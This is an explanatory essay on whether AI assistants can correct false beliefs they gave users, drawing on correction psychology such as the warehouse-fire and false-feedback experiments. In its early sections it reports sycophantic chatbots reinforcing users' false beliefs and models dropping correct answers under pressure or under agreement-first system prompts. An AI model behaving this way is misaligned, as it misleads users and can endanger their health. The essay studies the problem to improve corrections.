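# Can an AI system undo false beliefs it earlier instilled in users?

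## What it means to undo a belief, and how it is measured

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude sometimes give false answers, and users who believe a false answer may act on it, draw conclusions from it and pass it on. Undoing such a belief means getting the user who holds it to give it up and stop relying on it, so giving later users the right answer is not enough. Psychologists have studied for decades how people respond when they learn that an earlier claim was untrue, but experiments in which an AI system is the source of the false claim are much newer.

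Suppose a woman who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks an assistant whether she can also take ibuprofen for a sore knee. The assistant wrongly says she can, although the combination raises the risk of serious bleeding. She takes ibuprofen for a week and tells her brother, who is also on warfarin, that the combination is safe. When she later mentions some bruises in the same chat, the assistant says its earlier advice was a mistake. Nearly one in six adults report using consumer chatbots for health information, according to *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms*.

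### How an assistant comes to plant a falsehood

The error in the ibuprofen answer was unintentional. Such errors can come from false material in a model's training data or from details the model invents to fill gaps, which researchers call hallucination. Models often give reasons for their false claims. *Generative AI and health misinformation*, a framework for studying the problem, describes how language models add causal explanations and scientific-sounding language to familiar health myths, making them more plausible and easier to remember. This probably also makes the myths harder to correct. *Debunking*, a 2017 meta-analysis covering 6,878 participants, found that corrections worked less well when people had generated reasons to support the falsehood. Reading an assistant's reasons differs somewhat from generating one's own, but a user who asks follow-up questions for half an hour may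 do some of both.

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, works differently because the user brings the false belief and the assistant strengthens it. Batista and Griffiths (2026) describe this mathematically in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. A user holds a hypothesis, h*, and asks for evidence. An unbiased source would draw the next piece of data from the real world, p(d | true process), and over many exchanges the user would settle on the hypothesis that fits reality best. A sycophantic assistant instead draws from p(d | h*), so it supplies the examples one would expect if the user were right. A perfectly rational user who mistakes these examples for independent evidence becomes more confident in h* without getting closer to the truth.

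Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people with a number puzzle. Participants saw the sequence 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind it, which was that all three numbers are even. They stated a guess in each of three rounds, and a chatbot showed them new sequences between guesses. When the sequences came from a random list of even numbers, 29.5% of participants found the rule. When the chatbot ran on GPT-5.1 with no instructions about which sequences to pick, 5.9% did. When the researchers told the chatbot to pick sequences that fitted both the participant's guess and the true rule, 8.4% did, although nothing that group saw was false. A user can therefore come away with a firmer false belief without having received a false statement, and the assistant then has no statement to take back.

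In the simulations in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026), a chatbot that both fabricated evidence and flattered the user generally produced more runaway false beliefs than one that only fabricated evidence. This held even for simulated users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic.

Finally, whoever deploys a model can instruct it in ways that produce falsehoods, usually through a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini under several system prompts on questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of truthfulness. After each answer, a simulated user repeatedly pressed for a different one. The model was right 81.9% of the time with a prompt that put accuracy ahead of agreement, 59.6% with no added prompt, and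 8.7% with a prompt that put agreement ahead of accuracy. A deployer can also instruct a model to promote a particular falsehood, as researchers did when they had chatbots argue for conspiracy theories.

### Detecting, reaching, persuading

Undoing a false belief, whatever its origin, takes three steps. The system must detect its error, the correction must reach the woman on warfarin, and her belief must change.

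Assistants often apologise and change their answer when a user objects, but this does not necessarily mean they have detected an error. In the TruthfulQA results, the same model held on to many more correct answers when instructed to in its system prompt, so without that prompt it was giving up answers it could have defended. An assistant that abandons true and false claims alike under pressure has not detected anything, and the user can learn very little from its apology about which of its two answers to believe. Developers also have some reason to leave this as it is, because participants in Naveed and Fain's user studies rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful and less satisfying than the others.

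A correct diagnosis doesn't help a user who never hears about it. The woman might not have reopened the chat. In a new one, the assistant could have connected her bruises to its earlier advice only if it had persistent memory, meaning notes about a user that an assistant saves and reads in later conversations. A developer who finds that a whole model version is misleading people can order a rollback, which replaces it with an earlier version. This stops the new false answers, but by itself it doesn't notify the people who already received false answers. Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2022), in *The Psychological Drivers of Misinformation Belief and its Resistance to Correction*, a review of the psychological research, note that even the best correction cannot reach everyone who holds the false belief.

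In most experiments on corrections, the researchers know what is false, because they chose it, and they show the correction to every participant. The results therefore measure only how well a correction works on people who see it. A developer has to discount them, because it must also find its model's errors and reach the affected users. Suppose a developer identifies half of its model's harmful errors, gets a correction to 40% of the users affected, and writes corrections that remove 80% of the added belief. If the users it reaches believed the falsehoods as strongly as the rest, the developer has undone 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 16%, of the damage.

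### Kinds of correction

A correction is any message telling a person that an earlier claim was false. Ecker and colleagues distinguish two forms. A retraction only withdraws the claim ("my earlier answer about ibuprofen was wrong"). A refutation also explains why it is false ("ibuprofen can irritate the stomach lining and makes it harder for blood to clot, so with warfarin it can cause dangerous bleeding"). *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* instead defines a refutation as a correction that supplies an alternative explanation, but the two terms are worth keeping separate. An alternative explanation is a true account that replaces the false claim in someone's understanding of an event. For example, if people believe that negligence caused a fire, evidence of arson gives them another cause.

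People may keep using a falsehood in their reasoning after it has been corrected, even if they remember the correction. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. In the classic experiments about a warehouse fire, readers kept using a cause that a later message had withdrawn. The effect fits what psychologists know about memory, in which the original claim remains alongside the correction and the two compete whenever something brings the subject to mind. Detailed refutations generally work better than bare retractions. Ecker and colleagues attribute this partly to the gap a retraction leaves in an explanation, since people want to know what caused the fire and may prefer a withdrawn cause to having none.

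People tend to judge a statement truer because they have heard it before. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) examined this tendency, known as the illusory truth effect, across 182 studies. A false claim that an assistant has repeated in ten replies therefore has an advantage over a correction that appears once.

The effect of a correction may also depend on who delivers it. A self-correction comes from the assistant that made the false statement. In experiments, the correction often comes from researchers, who debrief participants at the end by telling them which information was false. Debriefings tend to be explicit and hard to miss, so they show what a correction can do under good conditions.

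### Two yardsticks

To see how much of a belief is left, researchers can ask people how strongly they believe the false statement, say from 0 to 100, at several points. Let B0 be belief before the falsehood, B1 belief after it, and B2 belief after the correction. Let C be the belief of comparable people who received only the correct information. Two quantities follow:

Share undone = (B1 − B2) / (B1 − B0)

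Residual influence = B2 − C

The share undone is the fall in belief after the correction divided by the rise that the falsehood caused, so 100% means belief has returned to its starting level. Residual influence compares belief among people who received the falsehood and then the correction with belief among people who received only the truth.

The two measures can differ widely. Suppose a group of warfarin patients rate the statement "ibuprofen is safe to take with warfarin" at 45 on average, because they don't know whether it is true. An assistant tells them it is safe, and the average rises to 85. After a correction, it falls back to 45. The share undone is (85 − 45) / (85 − 45), or 100%. But a similar group that got the right answer when they first asked averages 12, so the residual influence is 45 − 12, or 33 points. The correction returned the first group to their original uncertainty,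 but a correct answer at the start would have reduced it. Even a share undone above 100% would not show that no influence remains. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), belief fell below its starting level after the debriefing, but this doesn't show how it compares with the belief of people who heard only the facts.

The share undone is also a poor measure in cases of sycophancy. If a user already rates a false idea at 80 and a flattering assistant raises that to 85, a correction that brings it back to 80 scores 100%, even though the user still firmly believes something false. When the falsehood causes no rise, the formula divides by zero.

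Published research uses similar versions of both measures. In *Reply to*, a defence of their earlier meta-analysis of corrections to science misinformation, Chan and Albarracin (2025) describe two effects. The "correction effect" compares belief after the falsehood with belief after the correction. The "misinformation persistence effect" compares belief after the correction with either the starting level or a control group. Their meta-analysis had combined the two into one number, counting persistence as negative. In *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) objected that this had produced a misleading null result, an average effect of 0.11 standard deviations that was not reliably different from zero. The correction effect on its own was 0.39. Chan and Albarracin reply that they never claimed corrections do nothing, and that the combined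 number was meant to show whether correction outweighs persistence. That is a reasonable question, but the combined number will be close to zero both when a correction removes much of a false belief but leaves much of it in place, and when a correction does nothing against a falsehood that had no effect. Reporting the two effects separately avoids this confusion, but only 28% of the experiments in the meta-analysis provided both.

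*Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness* describes the standard design that includes the right comparison. Some participants read a false cause and then a correction, some read only the false cause, and some never see it. Corrections typically reduce reliance on the false cause, but often not to the level of people who never saw it. The group that never saw it is a near substitute for C, but its members may have learned nothing about the true cause.

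B2 also depends on when researchers measure it. Belief regression is the partial return of a false belief in the days or weeks after a correction that worked at first. *Memory failure predicts belief regression after the correction of misinformation* (Swire-Thompson, Dobbs and colleagues, 2022) measures it as (d − i) / (p − i), where p is belief before the correction, i is belief immediately after it, and d is belief after a delay. A score of 0 means the correction held, and a score of 1 means belief returned to its original level. For eight false claims selected to allow a fair comparison with true ones, the average score after one month was 0.49, meaning that about half of the correction's effect had gone.

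### What to measure besides stated belief

A belief rating is the easiest measure to collect, but it can miss conclusions that a person drew from the false belief and still holds. The woman on warfarin may sincerely rate the ibuprofen claim as false and still blame her bruises on gardening, a conclusion she reached when she thought the drugs were safe. Experimenters look for such conclusions with questions that never mention the false claim directly. In one experiment in *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections*, participants answered three multiple-choice questions that tested their memory of each news report and five questions, on scales from 0 to 10, that tested what they inferred from it.

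Inferences drawn from a false belief seem harder to undo than the belief itself. In *Why Corrections (Partly) Fail*, van Huijstee, Vermeulen and colleagues (2026) had 263 Americans read an article about a fictional fraud and gave half of them a correction. The correction reduced belief in the fraud more than it reduced readers' conclusions about the character of the person involved. A second experiment with 429 Dutch adults found the same pattern across several formats of correction. This is plausible, because readers can accept that someone did not commit a particular fraud and still think that person is dishonest without contradicting themselves.

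People may still believe a corrected falsehood because they forgot the correction or because they remember it and don't accept it, so studies need separate questions about memory. Swire-Thompson and colleagues asked participants what they believed and what the researchers had told them. Participants believed the false claims in about 12% of cases right after the corrections and in 27% a month later. Cases in which they remembered the correction and disagreed with it stayed at 6 to 7%, while cases in which they wrongly remembered the researchers presenting the claim as true rose from 4% to 16%. This is fairly encouraging for a developer, since a reminder can fix forgetting, while disagreement calls for better evidence or a source that the user trusts more.

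Beliefs predict behaviour only weakly. Lee and Albarracín (2025), in *Changing beliefs or changing behavior?*, report an average correlation of 0.17 between the two, which means that belief accounts for about 3% of the variation in what people do. The correlation is higher, at 0.30, for beliefs about the consequences of an act, such as whether a vaccine has severe side effects. The ibuprofen claim belongs to this group, so correcting it has a better than usual chance of changing what the woman takes. But intentions and habits can persist after the beliefs that produced them have changed. If she now reaches for ibuprofen whenever her knee hurts, correcting her belief may not change what she takes, and the only way to find out is to ask her what she has taken since the correction.

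Her brother has heard the false claim but not the correction, and a questionnaire about her beliefs will not measure his. Ecker and colleagues point out that a public correction on social media can also change the minds of people who merely see it. A private chat has no such onlookers, so the correction reaches him only if she thinks to pass it on.

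## The warehouse-fire experiments: why a bare retraction fails

Much of the evidence for the continued influence effect comes from an invented story about a fire in a stationery warehouse. Wilkes and Leatherbarrow used it in a 1988 experiment, and other psychologists have adapted it many times since. Johnson and Seifert's *Memory and Discredited Information* (1992) describes one early version step by step, and their *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory* (1993) includes the text of the messages.

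### The paint, the gas and the empty closet

Each participant received a booklet of short messages, one to a page, and could not turn back to earlier pages. The story begins with an alarm call from the warehouse at 8:58 p.m. A fire captain suggests that a short circuit in the wiring of a closet started the fire. A police investigator named Lucas then passes on reports that the closet held cans of oil paint and pressurised gas cylinders. Later messages describe thick, oily smoke, intense heat, explosions, and toxic fumes that put two firefighters in hospital. Near the end, Lucas sends a second message saying that the closet "had actually been empty before the fire". The shipping supervisor lists the building's contents, mostly paper, envelopes, school supplies and photocopiers.

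Paint and gas, unlike envelopes, would explain the oily smoke, explosions and fumes. Lucas retracts the claim about paint and gas without offering another explanation for what the firefighters saw.

After reading, participants wrote down everything they remembered, spent ten minutes on an unrelated task and filled in a questionnaire. Ten questions tested their memory of facts. Ten more asked for inferences, such as "What could have caused the explosions?" and "For what reason might an insurance claim be refused?" The last two asked whether they had noticed any correction or contradiction. A scorer who didn't know which version each person had read counted the answers consistent with flammable materials having been stored carelessly.

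The 1992 experiment involved 64 University of Michigan students. Those whose booklet described the closet as empty from the start gave 1.3 such answers on average. Those who read about the paint and gas and then, several pages later, the retraction gave 3.5. A third group read the retraction on the page right after the paint and gas and still gave 4.0. Forgetting cannot explain this, because more than 90% of the corrected readers recalled the retraction, and the pattern stayed the same when Johnson and Seifert excluded those who didn't.

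### What evidence of arson changed

That experiment had no group that read about the paint and gas without a retraction, so it could not show how much the retraction achieved. In 1993, Johnson and Seifert added such a group, along with one that was told of another possible cause of the fire. They divided 81 students among four versions of the booklet. The figures are averages per reader.

| What the booklet contained | Answers fitting paint and gas | Answers fitting arson | Direct mentions of paint or gas |
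|---|---|---|---|
| Paint and gas, never retracted | 4.32 | 1.47 | 3.47 |
| Paint and gas, then a bare retraction | 4.14 | 1.33 | 3.71 |
| Paint and gas, then a retraction and evidence of arson | 2.60 | 4.00 | 3.25 |
| Empty closet and evidence of arson | 2.10 | 4.33 | 0.29 |

The bare retraction barely reduced the number of answers blaming paint and gas. Adding evidence of arson brought that number most of the way down to the level of readers who had never heard of paint or gas. With the bottom row as the starting level, the bare retraction undid about 8% of the effect, and the retraction with arson undid about 77%. The 8% is rough, because readers in the bottom row had arson to consider and readers of the bare retraction did not. But a companion experiment that never mentioned arson gave a similar result. Its bare retraction lowered the count from 3.88 to 3.40, against 1.13 in a comparison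 group. That drop is about 17% of the effect and was not statistically significant.

In the arson message, firefighters had found petrol-soaked rags near the bales of paper and several emptied steel drums, and the owner denied knowing anything about them. Nobody in the story says that someone set the fire deliberately, but readers inferred it and then no longer needed the paint to explain the fire. The arson evidence did not work by making the retraction easier to remember, since 75% of that group recalled it, compared with 95% of the group that got the retraction alone.

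The last column of the table shows that readers who had the arson evidence still mentioned the paint or gas 3.25 times on average without noting that Lucas had withdrawn the claim. Some of these mentions are weak evidence of belief because they came from the free-recall summaries, where readers may have been repeating the messages. But the mentions show that readers still remembered the original claim after getting the alternative explanation, which mainly changed what they used the claim for.

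When Johnson and Seifert directly asked participants in the companion experiment what was responsible for the fire, only 13% named the paint and gas, although 65% had mentioned them at least once without qualification. A developer who asks misled users whether they still believe the false answer could similarly underestimate how many it still influences.

### Why readers keep using a withdrawn cause

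Johnson and Seifert favoured a causal explanation. A reader builds a mental model of the event in which the paint and gas cause the smoke and explosions, so removing them leaves a gap. *Did he or didn't he?* (Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual version of this account, in which people find gaps uncomfortable and prefer a complete but wrong model to a correct but incomplete one. This account predicts the arson result.

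The companion experiment also supports this. Its comparison group read that the manager of a shop across the street, which sold oil paint and gas cylinders, had raised the alarm. When asked later, 80% of these readers remembered what the shop sold, but they rarely used it to explain the fire. Remembering the paint and gas was therefore not enough to produce the effect; the materials also had to be somewhere they could have caused the fire.

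Another account is that the retraction fails during recall, when it competes with the claim. A question about explosions brings the gas cylinders to mind automatically, while recalling the retraction takes effort. This would explain how readers could report the retraction when asked about corrections but ignore it when asked about explosions. The shop experiment doesn't rule out this account, since a question about explosions in a warehouse may not remind anyone of a shop.

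The failure could also come earlier, when people read the correction. They may store "the closet was empty" as one more fact without reconsidering what they had concluded about the smoke. *You don't have to tell a story!*, a study of correction formats, names this failure of integration and the failure of retrieval as the two main candidates. The gap account is partly a theory of why integration fails, because a mental model is hard to revise when there is nothing to fill the gap. *The continued influence effect and situation models* reports evidence that people fail to update their models. In its example of the effect, a waterworks shuts down after people find dead fish in the water. Readers first learn that a company dumped toxic chemicals, then that no evidence incriminates the company and that it met all standards. They still tend to agree that the company should take responsibility.

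In the 1992 experiment, readers who found the retraction on the next page had little to revise, because the messages about smoke, explosions and fumes came afterwards. They still used the paint and gas as often as readers who had spent several pages building on them. Johnson and Seifert concluded that people can draw new inferences from a claim after learning that it is false. A correction that only revises earlier conclusions would not prevent this.

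In 2026, van Huijstee and colleagues proposed another explanation for why conclusions about an accused person's character outlast belief in the accusation. They argue that correcting a piece of evidence often does not logically address what people inferred from it. A reader who has decided that the warehouse owner is careless can still think so after learning that the closet was empty, even if the reader remembers the correction and takes it fully into account. This lingering belief differs from the effect in the fire experiments, where people gave answers that the retraction directly contradicted.

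A better explanation of the facts may not remove the other conclusions people drew from a false claim. Van Huijstee's dissertation, *As a Matter of Fact, Facts Don't Always Matter* (2026), reports that corrections, especially strong ones that explained the error, lowered belief in a false claim more than they improved the negative attitudes it had produced. Van Huijstee argues that research measuring only belief has probably overestimated how well corrections work.

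### How large the effect is

A close replication of the fire experiment found the same effect, though smaller. Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023), in *I know It's false, but I keep thinking*, gave a French translation of the story to 44 people online. For each of six questions, participants divided ten points among four possible answers according to how plausible they found them. Those who had read about the paint and gas and then the retraction gave an average of 21.7 of their 60 points to answers based on the false claim. Those who had never read the claim gave 15.8, close to the 15 that an even split would produce. The difference was 0.69 standard deviations, less than half the 1.52 in the best-known version of the experiment, which Johnson and Seifert published in 1994. With so few participants, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.08 to 1.29.

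Across many kinds of material, the average effect that remains after a correction is much smaller. *A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2019) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that corrections do not entirely eliminate the effect of a falsehood. The remaining effect was a correlation of 0.05, or about a tenth of a standard deviation. For falsehoods about science, Chan and Albarracin found a larger persistence effect of 0.34 standard deviations and a correction effect of similar size.

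These estimates vary widely, and no single number describes how much influence a false claim keeps after a correction. The fire story probably gives a high figure because the false claim is the best available explanation for several striking details and is then withdrawn without a replacement. Many false claims explain less. An assistant's wrong answer about a museum's opening hours explains nothing else the user knows, so a simple retraction may be enough. A wrong diagnosis of a car fault is much more like the claim in the fire story, because it explains the symptoms the user has noticed.

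Walter and Murphy (2018), in *How to unring the bell*, measured how much corrections reduce belief in misinformation, rather than how much of its influence remains. Across 65 attempts at correction, they found a moderate average effect, a correlation of 0.35. Appeals to coherence, which explain events without the falsehood, worked best (0.55). Rebuttals after the falsehood (0.38) worked better than warnings before it (0.16). Van Huijstee's dissertation likewise found correction afterwards more effective than forewarning. A standing notice that an assistant can make mistakes is a very general forewarning, so developers should probably not expect much from it.

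Walter and Murphy also found that corrections had weaker effects for politics (0.15) and marketing (0.18) than for health (0.27), and much weaker effects for real-world misinformation (0.14) than for claims researchers had made up (0.48). People have no stake in a fictional warehouse and no earlier beliefs about it. The real-world figure is therefore the more sobering one for a developer, although a detail invented by an assistant may be as new to a user as the paint and gas were to Johnson and Seifert's students.

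Walter and Tukachinsky also found that corrections worked better when they were coherent, fitted the audience's worldview and came from the source of the falsehood. They worked less well when the falsehood had come from a credible source, had been repeated or had gone uncorrected for some time. A trusted assistant's credibility therefore makes its errors harder to correct, but the assistant has the advantage of being the source that can retract them.

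*Continued influence of misinformation in times of COVID‐19* found that corrections countered the persuasive effects of positive misinformation but left some of the effects of negative misinformation in place. The corrections reduced both by about the same amount, but the negative messages had changed attitudes more to begin with. An assistant that wrongly tells a user that a medicine, a company or a relative is dangerous may therefore have more to undo than one that wrongly praises them, even if its correction is just as good.

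### When a retraction was enough

In some experiments, many of them about people, retractions removed all detectable influence of the false claim. Mickelberg and colleagues describe an earlier study by Ecker and Rodricks in which participants read mostly neutral statements about a university student, along with a false claim that he had slapped his girlfriend during an argument. After the retraction, they judged him no more harshly than participants who had never read the claim.

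One possible reason is that the slap explained nothing else in the story, so removing it left no gap. Mickelberg and colleagues tested this idea by having participants read 27 statements about a man called John, supposedly from people who knew him. Most were neutral, but in the first experiment one said that he had had an affair with his best friend's wife, and a later one said that John and his own wife had met with a marriage therapist. The affair would explain the meeting with the therapist, much as the gas cylinders explained the explosions. Some participants then read an explicit retraction of the affair. In one of three such experiments, each with a different accusation, the accusation still had a detectable influence after the retraction. In the other two, it had none.

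Some of the same researchers had also found no continued influence in an earlier version, but participants rated John repeatedly throughout that task, which may have drawn their attention to the latest information. In the 2025 experiments, participants rated him only at the end, as in fire experiments, so repeated ratings cannot explain the two new cases in which the retraction worked.

Mickelberg and colleagues leave open what made the difference, but their materials suggest an explanation. They deliberately chose linking statements that did not strongly imply the accusation on their own. A couple may see a therapist for many reasons, so a reader who stops believing in the affair can still easily explain the visit. Explosions in a building full of envelopes are harder to explain without the retracted cause. Their retraction was also unusually clear. It was labeled "RETRACTION" and put "NOT"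 in capitals, while readers could mistake Lucas's second message for another routine update.

Existing beliefs may supply the connections that a story lacks. Mickelberg and colleagues cite work by Thorson in which a false allegation that a politician had taken donations from a convicted felon continued to hurt the politician after it was corrected, but only among supporters of the other party. In another of their own studies, a false psychiatric diagnosis continued to affect how people judged a patient. In both cases, the false claim fitted what many participants may already have believed about politicians on the other side or people with mental illness.

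The successful retractions could easily have left an influence too small to detect. The first experiment about John had 301 participants, and the researchers had planned for at least 244 so that they could detect a small-to-medium effect, roughly equivalent to a correlation of 0.2. The average effect in Walter and Tukachinsky's meta-analysis was smaller, at 0.05.

A retraction can also look successful because people who never saw the false claim make the same mistake. In one experiment in *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections*, corrected readers relied on the false cause no more than readers who had never seen it. The researchers suggest that the false causes were plausible enough for people to guess them anyway, particularly a week later, when they remembered less of the reports. Residual influence was therefore close to zero, but many readers may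 still have been wrong about the cause. A developer who cannot tell which users saw an error can take some reassurance from the same experiment, because corrections did not increase reliance on the false claim among people who had never seen it.

### Correcting one wrong answer

Suppose the woman on warfarin, who has been taking ibuprofen for her knee, tells the assistant that she has bruises on her arms and that her gums bleed when she brushes her teeth. The assistant tells her that she is low in vitamin C. The answer is wrong, but it explains both symptoms. She buys supplements, blames her diet and sees no reason to call her doctor.

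In a bare retraction, the AI would say, "I was wrong to tell you that low vitamin C is causing your bruises and bleeding gums. Please disregard that." The user would then have two symptoms and no explanation for them, like the readers who learned only that the closet was empty. She may well keep taking the supplements.

A refutation would add a reason to accept the correction: "A shortage bad enough to cause bleeding usually takes at least several weeks of eating almost no fruit or vegetables, and you told me you eat both every day." She can check this reason against what she knows, but it still doesn't tell her why she is bruising.

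A refutation with an alternative explanation would go on: "A more likely cause is the ibuprofen you have been taking with warfarin. Both drugs increase the risk of bleeding, so together they could explain the bruises and the gums. You also first noticed the bruises a few days after you started the ibuprofen. Don't take any more of it, and call your doctor or warfarin clinic today, because this kind of bleeding can become serious." The new cause explains everything the old one did, and also the timing.

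The fire experiments strongly favour this last version over the first. They provide less evidence about the refutation without an alternative, because Johnson and Seifert's 1992 and 1993 experiments did not include a message that explained why the report about the closet had been wrong without giving another cause. Van Huijstee's results suggest also addressing the conclusions the user has drawn for herself. The assistant could say that the supplements won't fix the bleeding and that nothing she has described points to a poor diet. It can do this better than a newspaper correction can, because it can ask her what she has done and concluded since the first answer.

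Correction is harder when the assistant knows its answer was wrong but doesn't know the right one. Suppose she has taken no ibuprofen. The arson result shows the danger of offering the next most plausible cause instead. Readers who learned about the rags and drums gave almost as many arson answers as readers who had never heard of the paint, though nobody in the story had confirmed arson. An alternative explanation doesn't have to be true to displace the old one. A language model can easily produce a fluent guess, and presenting it as the answer could replace one false belief with another.

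Kan, Pizzonia and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring factors that mitigate the continued influence of misinformation*, suggest that readers who get a correction without an alternative explanation remain undecided, and then readily accept plausible options on a questionnaire. A user in that state may accept the first explanation they hear from a relative or find in a search.

The assistant can instead say what it has ruled out, what it doesn't know and how she could find out: "Low vitamin C is very unlikely, for the reasons I gave. I don't know what is causing the bleeding. One possibility is that your warfarin is having too strong an effect, and a blood test called an INR can check that. Please call your clinic today and ask for one." This gives her a possible cause without asserting it. An assistant asked about an unfolding news event could do much the same. None of these experiments tested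 this kind of correction, so the case for it rests on the gap account. If she comes back with a high INR, the assistant should connect that result to the bruises and the gums, and remind her that vitamin C was not the cause.

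## The false-feedback experiments: when the source of the falsehood takes it back

In the fire story, the investigator Lucas never explains how he made his mistake about the paint and gas, so a reader might reasonably wonder which of his messages to trust. Another line of experiments leaves much less room for doubt, because the researchers tell participants something false, then admit that they made it up and explain how. An assistant that corrects itself is similar in that one source makes both statements, but the assistant usually has far less information about where its error came from.

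### Invented scores

In *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975) ran two experiments with a total of 60 high school students and 144 undergraduates, all female. Participants tried to tell authentic suicide notes from fake ones, supposedly as a test of social sensitivity and empathy. They then received scores that had nothing to do with their answers. A short summary of the research, Changing Minds' *Belief Perseverance*, gives the scores as 10, 17 or 24 out of 25, each given to a third of the participants. Afterwards the researchers explained that they had fixed the scores in advance and assigned them at random.

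Participants who had "succeeded" still rated their ability higher, and expected to do better at the task, than those who had "failed". *Perseverance of Social Theories* (Anderson, Lepper and Ross, 1980), a follow-up by some of the same psychologists, reports that the participants had understood and accepted the debriefing. Pride cannot be the whole explanation, because in the second experiment, observers who watched other people receive their scores and overheard the debriefing also kept their first impressions of those people's ability.

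In these experiments, it is clear how far beliefs should move after a correction, which is usually hard to judge because a person may have other grounds for a belief. The scores were random and carried no information about ability, so after the correction the "successful" and "unsuccessful" groups should have the same average opinion of themselves. Any remaining gap comes from the false scores.

### Telling people about the effect itself

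Ross and colleagues called this an outcome debriefing, because it dealt only with the score. Other participants received a process debriefing, which also discussed how first impressions can persist after the evidence for them has been discredited. The process debriefing generally removed the false beliefs participants had formed about themselves.

This probably happens because people find support for a score in their own memories before they learn that it is false. A student told that she failed may remember a time she misread a friend's mood and take it as a sign that she really is insensitive. Learning that the score was random doesn't cast doubt on this memory, which is accurate. A process debriefing gives her a reason to ask why she thought of that occasion and not of the times she read people well.

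Writing about debriefing in false-memory research, Greenspan and Loftus (2022) note that most early studies found that standard debriefings generally could not fully correct the effects of several kinds of manipulation. Researchers have since tried explaining how false feedback works behind the scenes, or holding longer, more personal debriefings, but fuller explanations do not always help. In her dissertation, Miketta found that the effects of false negative feedback could last a day or longer despite a debriefing. In another of her experiments, participants felt worse after supposed fellow players excluded them from a virtual ball-tossing game. Even the form of debriefing that researchers had thought most effective did not improve their mood, and some aftereffects lasted for hours.

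Feelings may be harder to reverse than beliefs about facts. Sherman and Kim (2002), in *Affective Perseverance*, taught people pleasant or unpleasant English meanings for Chinese characters and then told them the meanings were wrong. The participants continued to like or dislike the characters. Similarly, if an assistant wrongly tells a user that a mole looks cancerous and then corrects itself, the user may accept the correction but stay frightened.

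### Reasons that outlive their evidence

Anderson and colleagues tested whether people's own explanations sustain a discredited belief. They gave Stanford students booklets with case studies of one successful and one unsuccessful firefighter, along with each man's answers to a test of whether he preferred risky or cautious choices. In half the booklets the successful firefighter took more risks, and in the other half he took fewer. The students had to work out how risk-taking was related to success.

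The first experiment involved 70 students, and everyone who read the cases also wrote a page explaining the relationship. Most then learned that the researchers had invented information to suggest one relationship or the other, had assigned the booklets at random and did not know the true relationship. The researchers asked them to ignore the cases and answer the remaining questions from their personal beliefs. One question was how often successful and unsuccessful firefighters would choose the risky option.

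Students who had never seen the cases expected successful firefighters to choose the risky option 25.5 percentage points more often than unsuccessful ones. Among debriefed students, the difference was 36.0 points for those whose cases had favoured risk and −1.3 for those whose cases had favoured caution. Anderson and colleagues wrote that the students' theories had survived "virtually intact", which is somewhat too strong. The two groups were 66.0 points apart without a debriefing and 37.3 with one, so the debriefing removed about 43% of the gap on this question, and it removed about 29% on the other two measures. But the groups were small, and the overall reduction was not statistically significant.

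A second experiment, with results from 60 students, varied whether they wrote an explanation before the debriefing. The table shows the difference between students in the two versions on each measure.

| Measure | No debriefing | Debriefing, no written explanation | Debriefing after a written explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra risky choices expected from successful firefighters, in percentage points | 111.4 | 53.5 | 74.3 |
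| The same, for five new test questions | 80.6 | 36.0 | 67.6 |
| Predictions about four new trainees, on a scale from −4 to 4 | 5.2 | 0.8 | 3.8 |

The debriefing undid 52% to 85% of the difference among students who had written nothing, but only 16% to 33% among those who had written an explanation. The second range assumes that writing had not already strengthened students' belief before the debriefing. The experiment could not test this, because every student who wrote an explanation was also debriefed. The effect of writing was statistically significant for the three measures combined, but not for the first measure alone.

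What students wrote also seemed to matter. In the first experiment, belief lasted longer in students who gave a general reason than in those who only restated that the successful man in the booklet had made riskier choices. An example of a general reason is that a good firefighter braves danger to save people from a burning building while a poor one stands by. The second experiment showed a weaker difference in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant.

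Anderson and colleagues point out that people build such explanations to fit the evidence they have, so the explanations support that evidence, but once built they no longer depend on it. A scientist who has worked out why early humans would have settled in a region, perhaps because it had water and game, will still find settlement likely after learning that the fossils found there were fake. The students could have explained the opposite relationship equally well, by describing a firefighter who weighs the dangers while a reckless colleague rushes in, but nobody had asked them to. One student warned the researchers that it would be "impossible to convince anybody that the true relationship is negative", not knowing that other students had just been convinced that it was.

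In discussions afterwards, the students described the debriefing accurately, and none suspected it was untrue. They considered it irrelevant because the relationship now seemed right to them for other reasons.

### When one source says both "P" and "not P"

Those students trusted the debriefing, but a listener could doubt it, because someone who has just admitted to saying something false may be wrong again. That possibility changes what a rational person should believe after a retraction.

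Suppose the woman on warfarin thinks there is a 30% chance that ibuprofen is safe for her, so her starting odds are 3 to 7. She also considers her assistant 90% reliable, meaning it would say ibuprofen is safe 90% of the time if that were true and 10% of the time if it were false. When the assistant says ibuprofen is safe, by Bayes' theorem she should multiply her odds by 9 (90% divided by 10%), which gives 27 to 7, or a probability of about 79%.

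Then the assistant says "not P". If she trusts the retraction as much as she trusted the claim, she divides the odds by 9 and returns to 0.30. But the contradiction may have shaken her trust, so that she now thinks the assistant is only 60% reliable. A statement from a source that is 60% reliable changes the odds by a factor of 60/40, or 1.5. Her final belief depends on which statements she applies this lower figure to.

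| Reliability she gives the claim | Reliability she gives the retraction | Final belief in P |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 0.30 |
| 90% | 60% | 0.72 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.30 |
| 60% | 90% | 0.07 |

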